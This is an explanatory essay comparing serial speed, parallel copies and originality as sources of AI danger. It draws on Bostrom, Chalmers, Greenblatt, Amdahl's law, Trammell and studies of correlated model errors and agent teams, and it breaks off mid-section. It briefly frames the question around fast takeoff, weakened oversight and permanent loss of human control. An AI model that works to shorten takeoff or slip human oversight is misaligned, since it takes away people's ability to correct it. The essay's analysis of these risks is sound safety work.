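# Is speed or originality the more dangerous dimension of AI capability?

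## Speed, copies and originality as three kinds of AI advantage

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may be more capable than people because it thinks faster, runs as many copies at once, or has ideas that people would not have had. Researchers who worry about advanced AI disagree over which of these advantages is the most dangerous. This matters because a safeguard against one can be nearly useless against another. For example, slowing a system down gives a human reviewer more time to check its plan, but this helps little if the reviewer could not understand the plan at any speed.

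A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows how the advantages differ. He imagined cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Thirty-one dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the remaining board. The research problem is to prove this, first for the ordinary board and then for larger ones.

If a competent researcher who knows only one method, trying placements of dominoes and ruling them out, could think 100 times faster, she would get through 100 days of casework in one. Each deduction would still rest on the one before. If 100 identical researchers worked at normal speed instead, they could divide the cases, with one taking every arrangement with a horizontal domino in a certain spot and another taking the vertical ones. They would also finish in about a day, plus the time needed to share out the work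 and combine the results. A single researcher of ordinary speed could prove that no arrangement works by looking at the colours of the squares. The missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but a domino always covers one of each. This argument holds for a board of any size.

On this problem the third researcher's advantage is far greater than a factor of 100. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) recounts that any proof of the result must be exponential in size if it uses resolution, a basic system of logic that combines two statements at a time to get a third. Suppose each extra row and column doubled the work. A hundredfold gain in speed or staff would then let the researchers handle only six or seven more rows (2 to the power 6.6 is about 100) before they were stuck again. A better representation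 removes the obstacle. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) describes computer proofs that scan the board column by column and count modulo 3, using lemmas to cut the overhead. These proofs reach boards 318 squares wide before they run to a million clauses (the individual statements of the proof), and from a width of 380 they are shorter than the formula that states the puzzle.

The chessboard problem favors originality because a single insight solves it, but many problems have no such shortcut. Screening 10,000 known chemicals for toxicity goes faster with more workers, while a long calculation in which every line depends on the previous one goes faster with a quicker worker. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), suggests that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact online ten times sooner, while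 ten people searching at the same time would save only a little time.

Serial speed is how fast one AI instance (one running copy of a model) completes a chain of steps, each dependent on the last, compared with a person. Parallel copies are instances of the same AI working at the same time. Originality is the ability to produce correct and useful ideas that experts in the field had not had and would not soon have reached. If any good team would have found the colouring argument within a week, an AI that found it first has shown speed rather than originality.

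### Bostrom's three forms and Chalmers's two explosions

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the human level. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

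The first kind of advantage is extreme serial speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a detailed simulation of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original. The simulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Collective superintelligence matches parallel copies less closely. The reading-group guide mentions companies, governments and academic fields as possible examples of collective intelligence, and their members differ in knowledge and approach. Copies of one model start with the same training, so they probably share blind spots. In the chessboard case, 100 identical researchers who never think of colour are no closer to the short proof than one of them.

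Originality is narrower than Bostrom's "quality", which covers any intellectual task that people cannot do in practice. He explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, or people who have a certain mental faculty with people who lack it. A mind could be superior in this way at persuasion or military strategy without ever contributing an idea to a science. Originality also requires less, since a system needs only one correct and useful idea that experts would not soon have reached, even if it is poor at everything else. An AI that proves a surprising theorem has therefore shown originality in mathematics, which falls short of quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, but they differ in what they can do at the start.

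Four years before Bostrom's book, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) drew a related distinction in *The Singularity* between two arguments for runaway progress. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine smarter than people designs a machine smarter than itself, and the process repeats. In a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, AI designers build faster processors, run on them and finish the next design sooner. If speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers called the two explosions logically independent and did not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. In a footnote, he described a counterpart for copies, a "population explosion" of artificial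 researchers.

Chalmers also considered the two explosions together. To put his example into numbers, suppose each generation of machines takes two years of its designers' working time and is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. At constant speed, eight generations would take 16 years, and the eighth would have slightly more than twice the starting intelligence. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, the same eight generations take just under four years. The extra speed brings the eighth design forward by about 12 years without improving the quality of any design. Chalmers accepted that physics prevents this process from continuing without limit. Even the finite version assumes that each 10 percent gain is as easy to find as the one before. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained self-accelerating growth a strong assumption in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google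 DeepMind report on AI progress past the human level.

### What counts as a new idea

An idea may be new to the model that produces it, new to the experts in a field, or new in the stronger sense of giving the field a concept that changes how its members think. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden worked out much of this for human creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still been creative. Boden calls this psychological creativity, and she reserves historical creativity for ideas that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before.

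Even the weakest sense of originality is hard to establish for a language model. The girl has not read the play, but a model is trained on an enormous amount of published text, and outsiders can seldom rule out that the text contained the idea. A model that produces the colouring argument today may be recalling it, and even if it worked the argument out afresh, mathematicians would learn nothing from it.

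Originality as defined above belongs to the second sense, but it is a little stricter than Boden's historical creativity because the idea must also be one that experts would not have reached soon. The third sense is the far end of the same scale. Boden describes styles of thought, such as a theory in chemistry or a school of painting, as spaces that people can explore. Exploring a style can turn up ideas that it already allowed but no one had noticed, much as a driver who takes a side road may find a village that was on the map all along. Most new theorems are found this way. Changing the style itself makes possible some thoughts that the old style ruled out.

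*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a 2025 survey, uses Boden's scheme to sort methods for getting scientific ideas out of language models. According to the survey, methods that recombine existing concepts should yield combinations, methods that search systematically should yield exploration, and methods that challenge established assumptions should come closer to transformation. This classifies methods by how they work, not by how good the resulting ideas are. It is also a poor guide to danger, because an attack that joins two familiar techniques can do as much damage as one based on a new theory if no defender has thought of joining them.

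### Research taste

Good researchers also have research taste, which outsiders easily mistake for originality. *My research process*, a guide to doing research, defines it as the intuitions and judgments behind good decisions in a project, especially when feedback is slow and there are many options. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste (choosing a problem, noticing which anomaly deserves a closer look) and tactical taste (designing an experiment, interpreting an ambiguous result).

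In the chessboard case, taste comes before insight. A researcher places 30 dominoes, finds that the two squares left over are not side by side, starts again and gets the same result. It takes taste to decide that the leftover squares are worth an afternoon's thought. The original step is seeing that they always have the same colour, and that this settles whether the dominoes can cover the board. Someone can have taste without originality. A laboratory head, for example, may reliably pick the best of ten proposals without having been able to write any of them.

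*You can't skip exploration* breaks research output into throughput, how much insight a researcher gets from each observation, and how well they choose what to try next. Speed and copies raise throughput, while taste guides the choice of what to try. An AI with unremarkable ideas but excellent taste could therefore advance a field quickly by wasting fewer experiments, and an observer who saw only the rate of results might mistake its taste for originality.

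### Takeoff, oversight and what "more dangerous" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the reading-group series, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Its length determines which responses are feasible. Governments might negotiate a treaty during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one only precautions already in place would help.

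Forecasts of how long the transition to superhuman AI will take are hard to compare because they use different start and end points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from the full automation of coding to AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues measure from a system of median human ability to one that outperforms large groups of experts in almost all areas.

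Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI is doing, judge it and correct it in time. Any two of these are of little use without the third. If an AI agent rewrites part of a bank's payment software, for example, the engineers need a record of the change, enough understanding to tell whether it is safe, and a chance to undo it before customers lose money.

An advantage can count as "more dangerous" because it does more to shorten takeoff, weaken oversight, or make catastrophic harm possible, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Speed may be worse in one of these ways and originality in another, so two people who disagree about which is more dangerous may simply have different harms in mind. For example, a very fast system that does only familiar kinds of AI research might shorten takeoff a good deal without producing any new weapon. An original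 system that works at a human pace might give a small group a method of attack for which no defence exists, without speeding up AI research.

### Raising one advantage at a time

A fair comparison would increase one advantage while holding the other two fixed. Two published arguments come close. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting an AI's hardware so that it processes information at about the human rate. They saw that such a system could still be qualitatively superintelligent, so they assumed further limits in its software. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers the opposite case, an AI that learns only to imitate people. Its ideas might stay near the human level, yet it could still surpass people through speed, breadth of knowledge and rapid communication among millions of instances. According to the paper, self-replication alone may be enough to surpass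 them. If so, superhuman capability does not require superhuman ideas. But most of the argument increases speed, knowledge and numbers together, so it gives little indication of how much each contributes.

Real systems seldom allow a cleaner test because computing power contributes to all the advantages. Genewein and colleagues point out that more of it can go into longer chains of sequential thought or into more work side by side, and that developers can copy a digital system exactly, including its memory. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the effective compute can train a more capable model, run more copies of it and let each copy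 reason for longer in the same year.

Individual achievements also combine these advantages. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent feats includes the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Programmers already knew how to do that, so the gain came mostly from speed and copies. The list also includes faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which an AI system found by evolving candidate programs. In that case, the number of attempts is hard to separate from the novelty of the result.

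Originality also has no unit of measurement. Ten times the speed and ten times the copies are clear quantities, but according to the guide to Bostrom's chapter, it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a given factor. The comparison therefore has to be made case by case, between what a particular new idea makes possible and what more speed or more copies would have achieved without it.

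## What faster thinking gains and what it has to wait for

Serial speed is the easiest of the three advantages to measure, because a language model does much of its thinking in writing. It writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer runs a calculation through all the model's layers in order, and it cannot finish one token until the previous one is done. A model that reasons before it answers writes out its reasoning in the same way, so the speed at which it produces tokens limits how fast it can work through a single chain of thought.

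### What limits the rate

For each token, fetching the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep the weights in memory on separate chips. Cerebras (2026), a maker of rival hardware, explains that the weights have to move to the processor again for every token. Suppose a model needs 50 gigabytes of weights per token and its GPU can read 5 terabytes a second. Each read then takes a hundredth of a second, so the model cannot generate one answer faster than 100 tokens a second, however fast the processor does the arithmetic.

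Spreading the model over more GPUs leaves each with fewer weights to read, but the GPUs must then synchronize at every layer. Past a certain point, according to Cerebras, adding hardware makes a single answer slower. It still lets the operator answer more people at once, which adds copies rather than speed. To avoid this slowdown, Cerebras uses a chip the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its processor cores. It divides OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol among several of these chips, so the weights stay in place and only intermediate results move between chips.

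Speed also costs money. Once a GPU has fetched some of a model's weights, it can use them for many customers' tokens before fetching more. The cheapest way to run a model is therefore to serve a large group together, but everyone in the group waits longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in TrustList's software directory, lists OpenAI's prices for its most capable GPT-6.2 model. Slow batch processing costs half the standard price, a fast mode costs double, and a faster mode called Ultrafast costs triple, rising to six times the standard price in March 2027. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, put 80 percent of its AI spending one April into the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode at six times the price. Many of its engineers then refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode.

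The other way to get speed is to use a smaller model, which has fewer weights to fetch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a reduced version of a programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. The reduced version scores 58.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of software work, against 77.3 percent for the full model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. The chip company Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The main drawback, according to CNX Software's report on the Taalas HC1 chip (2026), is that the chip can run no other model because Taalas builds this one into the circuits.

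### Generation speed compared with people

The most capable models are much slower than that, though still fast by human standards. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Anthropic's leading model at 103 tokens a second (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard rate, with no change to the model. GPUs are catching up. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to eight times the standard rate for a newer OpenAI model on Nvidia's chips.

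Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 40. That is a little over five tokens a second for reading, about three for speech and about one for typing.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading | Multiple of speech | Multiple of typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 19 | 31 | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 140 | 225 | 840 |
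| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 190 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | over 17,000 | 3,200 | 5,100 | 19,000 |

These multiples overstate how much faster the models think. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, while a reasoning model may write pages before it answers, so an expert who sees the answer at once will still be faster. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 took 231 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to write about 24,000 tokens at its measured rate, and 44 minutes for each task in a standard set.

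The comparison between neurons and transistors is even further from measuring the speed of whole tasks. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a transistor can switch billions of times, so the hardware gap is a factor of a million or more. Forecasts of very fast minds often sound as if much of that gap will carry over to thinking speed. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, describes a possible near future with AIs "thinking thousands of times faster than humanity".

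Processors cycle far faster than neurons fire, but producing each token uses up most of that advantage. At 100 tokens a second, each token takes ten milliseconds. In that time, a neuron firing 200 times a second fires twice, while a two-gigahertz processor goes through 20 million cycles. The processor spends those cycles on billions of multiplications, layer after layer, and on waiting for data from memory. The brain needs few sequential steps because its tens of billions of neurons work at once and store their connections locally. An AI may also need hundreds of tokens for something a person grasps at a glance.

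### Greenblatt's estimate of 50 times human speed

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how fast AI systems would work at about the point where they fully automate research inside an AI company. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guessed that the company could run the equivalent of 20,000 instances, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI scientist and each 50 times as fast. The 50 comes from multiplying four factors:

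- 3 for working all hours without getting tired. A week has 168 hours, so the comparison is with someone who works 56 of them. Against a 40-hour week the factor would be 4.2.
- 5 for direct speed. Only this factor is serial speed in the strict sense.
- 2 for better coordination. This owes more to being digital than to being quick, since instances can pass on their working memory exactly where people would hold a meeting.
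- 2 for adjusting how much computation each step gets, or handing the work to a cheaper and faster model. This trades some quality for speed where the quality is not needed.

The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounded down for convenience and because he worried it was too high. The AI would therefore be about 17 times as fast as a human colleague during hours when both are working, and it would gain most of the rest of its lead on nights and weekends.

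All four factors are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each factor were a third smaller, the product would be 12. The direct factor could also be higher, since changing only the hardware made GPT-5.6 Sol generate text up to 14 times faster. But a model good enough to replace top scientists may well be larger than Sol, and so slower on the same chips.

Greenblatt expects AI speed to grow slowly beyond 50 times human speed. In his rough model, each tenfold increase in effective compute makes the AI only 1.25 times faster, but also allows three times as many copies and a large improvement in ability. A millionfold increase in effective compute would raise the speed to about 200 times human.

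### Amdahl's law

A project speeds up by less than its workers do if part of it is waiting. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computer programs in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human would finish the thinking in 1.6 days, but with the 20 days of waiting the project would still take 21.6 days, making it 4.6 times faster overall. At 200 times human speed, the project would take 20.4 days, so quadrupling the speed saves only 1.2 days. Faster thinking alone cannot make the project more than five times faster. Halving the waiting would cut the 21.6 days to 11.6.

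| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain at 50 times human speed | Gain at 200 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 95% | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 67 | 100 |

Work done entirely on computers also involves waiting. OpenAI estimates how long its programming models take over a task by adding up the time to write the output, read the input, run tools such as test programs, and send data over the network. Faster writing shortens only the first of these. In Cerebras's comparison with the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If writing was 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12 percent of the original time on the professional tasks went on things the new hardware did not affect, so no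 chip could make those tasks more than about nine times faster. But 14 is a maximum, so the true share of waiting was probably smaller.

Research has longer waits. Training a large model occupies a data center for weeks or months, and the run does not go faster just because its designer thinks quickly. Cells in a dish divide at their own pace, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Suppliers, regulators and the staff who must review the AI's work are slow too.

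Faster models can shorten some delays that look unavoidable. OpenAI describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, they can begin to fit several rounds into a working day, presumably because much of the overnight wait was for a model rather than for anything physical.

### Why generations of AI cannot become instantaneous

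The same limit applies to AI systems that build better AI systems. Solomonoff's speed explosion fits infinitely many doublings of speed into four years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asks what such a process needs, and calls the time from one system to its improved successor the generation time.

Capability can rise without limit before a fixed date only if two conditions hold. First, the gains must add up without limit, which is easy to satisfy because even a fixed gain per generation is enough. Second, generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit before a given date, so capability stays finite however large the gain per generation.

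Ord thinks a floor is very likely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades to develop, and a better way to train a base model takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system. He expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

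Progress could still be alarmingly fast if there is a minimum time per generation. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, down to a minimum of one month. The designers would complete five generations in the first two years, instead of the infinitely many that would fit without the minimum, and twelve a year after that. If each generation doubled capability, those twelve would multiply it 4,096-fold every year. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth accelerates while generation time falls, continues as a fast exponential once it stops falling, and levels off when improvements run out. He also points out that even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up of AI research would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

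### Is serial speed the decisive advantage?

The case for speed starts with the fact that one worker who is 50 times faster can do the work of 50 ordinary workers by taking their tasks in turn, without having to explain anything to colleagues. Fifty ordinary workers cannot match the fast one when each step depends on the last. Research often works this way, since a result changes what is worth trying next and new theories build on older ones. Many copies of an AI can propose next steps at once, but they make most of those proposals before the first result is known, so they cannot use it. Greenblatt concludes that in fields with long chains of dependent work, people could not keep up with very advanced AI unless they deliberately slowed it down.

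The advantage of speed also compounds over time. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human does 500 years of thinking in a decade. Nobody knows what one mind could do with that long on a single problem. The later years would probably yield less than the early ones, but anyone competing with the AI would still be at a disadvantage. A theory that people would otherwise have reached in 2100 would be a shock if it arrived in 2031, even if the AI's progress had been slowing for most of that time. Some of the thinking can also go into making the AI faster.

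Chess seems to be evidence against this. Programs gain rating points from each doubling of their thinking time, so steady gains require ever more of it. But the strength of this evidence depends on how progress is measured. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning. Progress that looks linear in rating can therefore look exponential in playing strength.

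Waiting time is a more serious difficulty. The AI gets 500 years of thinking but only ten years of experiments. This hardly matters in pure mathematics, because almost all the work is thinking and a computer can check many of the steps. It matters a great deal in drug development, where an AI with five centuries to think about a disease but only a decade of patient data would soon have to wait for more data from patients. Training new models falls in between, because the AI can test much of the code in minutes but cannot speed up a few long training runs.

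Defenders of speed can answer that the share of waiting is not fixed, because a fast thinker can use extra planning to avoid some experiments. In the 100-day project, another 80 days' worth of thinking takes the AI only 1.6 days. If that planning makes a quarter of the experiments unnecessary, it saves five days of waiting, and the project takes 18.2 days instead of 21.6. The speedup is then about 5.5, slightly above the limit of five. A larger saving would require better judgment about which experiments to run, or a new idea that makes them unnecessary, and more thinking does not guarantee either. A team that needs to know which of two training methods works better at full scale may still have to train both models.

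## What running many copies adds, and why the returns fall

With enough chips, the team can at least train both models at the same time and halve the wait. Running copies of an AI in parallel similarly shortens any thinking that can be split into independent parts.

A trained model is easy to copy because it is a file of weights. The developer trains it once, and each further instance needs only the computing power to run it. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) mentions a model, Kimi K2.6, that can run more than 300 agents (instances that use tools to carry out a task) in parallel for 12 hours from a single prompt.

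A company that hired 300 engineers would spend months briefing them. Copies have the same skills from the start, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. A developer can also give them the same context, which is the text available to an instance while it works. If one instance has spent a day studying a large program, the others can start with its notes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) points out that instances can share code and experiment logs without years of education.

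Separate contexts also help, because a model can get confused when one context holds too much similar text. Several instances that each hold part of the text can therefore use more of it than one instance that holds it all. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* makes this point and also cites Claude Research, a tool in which running searches and other tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent.

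### The parallelization penalty

Progress rarely grows in proportion to the number of workers. Economists model this with an exponent, lambda, where N times as many workers make N^lambda times as much progress. A lambda of 1 means progress is proportional to the number of workers, and a lambda of 0 means extra workers add nothing.

| Copies | lambda = 0.3 | lambda = 0.5 | lambda = 0.7 | lambda = 1 |
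|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 100 | 630 | 10,000 |

At a lambda of 0.5, 100 times as many copies give 10 times the progress, and each doubling of progress takes four times as many copies. Making one worker 100 times faster gives up to 100 times the progress on the thinking part of the work. Greenblatt forecasts 20,000 instances running at 50 times human speed. At this lambda, the copies would multiply progress by about 140, less than three times the 50-fold gain from speed on the thinking part.

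If a laboratory could make its AI a hundred times faster or run a hundred times as many copies for the same price, it should therefore choose speed. Laboratories seldom have that choice, because extra hardware mostly lets them run more copies.

### Trammell's argument for a ceiling

If the exponent lambda is fixed above zero, anyone with enough copies can make progress as fast as they like. At a lambda of 0.5, for example, a trillion researchers would immediately make progress a million times as fast as one. Trammell thinks this is implausible, although standard growth models of automated research assume it.

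His argument starts from the difference between goods and ideas. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one result, because anyone can reuse an idea freely and a second copy of it is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

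Some research can't be split among copies working in parallel. Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI experiments also have steps that must happen in sequence, and extra chips allow more training runs without shortening any of them.

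A laboratory cannot try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Someone has to choose which to try, and a good choice depends on what earlier experiments found.

Work that can be divided still needs coordination. A million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and fit the pieces together. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Software that coordinates a team of agents is one example. An accurate simulator of the factory line would be another, because many engineers could test changes on it at once. At any given time, the available technology limits how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. If the limit is 10,000, a laboratory with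 a million copies gets the work of 10,000. Raising the limit takes more research, which is limited in the same way.

Trammell believes that this technology has usually kept up in the past, so that a shortage of researchers was the bigger obstacle. Automation could change that. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find better algorithms, and the number of researchers could outgrow the means of using them. He distinguishes three cases:

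- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The ceiling then makes no difference, and progress explodes under the same conditions as in the standard models.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, say from a doubling every year to a doubling every three months, without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

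Economists often judge whether an explosion is likely by comparing how quickly algorithms have improved with the effort that went into them. In Trammell's model, rapid improvement relative to effort is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

The argument gives strong reasons to expect a limit on how much extra copies help, but almost no information about where that limit is. Trammell himself expects a large one-time jump when machines replace human researchers, because copies are much easier to brief. If current tools could already use ten million copies, AI might transform the world long before the limit mattered. The limit also applies mainly to the number of copies. Faster chips would shorten the serial steps and better research taste would improve the choice of experiments, so either could keep accelerating research after extra copies stopped helping.

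### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model are more likely than a human team to duplicate work, because they tend to have the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a motto for a self-help page, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. For 79 percent of the requests, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

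To put 0.8 in context, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers on the same topic would score higher than that. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect remains but is smaller.

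Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the metaphors used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, so the models may just have learned a human habit.

A comparison with people is therefore essential, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides one, covering 23 models and 13 languages. In every language, repeated answers from one model were more alike than answers from about three different people. This comparison suits the question of copies, because an employer can either run one model many times or hire several people, though it would be an unfair test of whether a model is less creative than a person. Similarity averaged 0.857 within one model and 0.750 between models, so switching models brings more variety than asking the same one again.

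Shared mistakes can do more harm than shared metaphors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. If all forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. At 0.2, a correlation in the usual range for people, the limit is 5. The exact ratio between the two limits deserves little weight, because the human range comes from earlier research and a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

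Correlated errors do the most damage when there is no way to check which answers are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent, so a perfect checker choosing among their answers would have beaten the best model by 7.9 percentage points.

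Better models alone may not stop copies from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

Trammell accepts that AI instances now vary much less than human researchers and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred AI copies, each as clever as Einstein, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. But he expects instances to eventually vary more than people do, because developers can alter an artificial network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. Further training and continued learning on the job could produce this variety.

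Some evidence suggests that varying the agents can help more than adding identical copies. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different setups matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. Simple ways of getting variety have had mixed results. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling or unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The rewording mostly spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models were already producing. Trammell's forecast depends on training that produces new approaches without making the instances worse at research, which is much harder than changing a prompt.

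### What happens as teams grow

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested up to 100 agents at a time on 12 long tasks, including speeding up chip programs and writing proofs that a computer can check. All the agents ran the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours, and a checker scored every attempt. The agents worked either alone or in a team that shared an online forum, and only the best result counted.

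Adding more agents that worked alone soon stopped helping much. On every task, 50 of them achieved at least 81 percent of the improvement that 100 did. Simple statistics explain most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the average best score by less than the one before. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of 10 attempts is on average μ + 1.54σ, the best of 100 is μ + 2.51σ and the best of 1,000 is μ + 3.24σ.

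Small teams did better than lone agents because talking to each other raised their mean score. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100 lone agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, a gain of 13 percent, and the measured gain was 17 percent. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. At equal cost, such teams also beat five agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

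When Wang and colleagues increased a team from 64 to 100 agents, its score fell on all four tasks where they tried this, and ten separate teams of ten beat the 100-agent team by 8 to 30 percent. They blame copying, which spreads a good idea quickly but leaves nobody looking for a different one. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. However, they did only one to five runs for each team size, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so better software might have postponed the decline.

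Complete isolation is also wasteful. In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta had agents enter 30 past machine-learning competitions and recorded the average percentage of human entrants the agents beat. Each worker had its own GPU.

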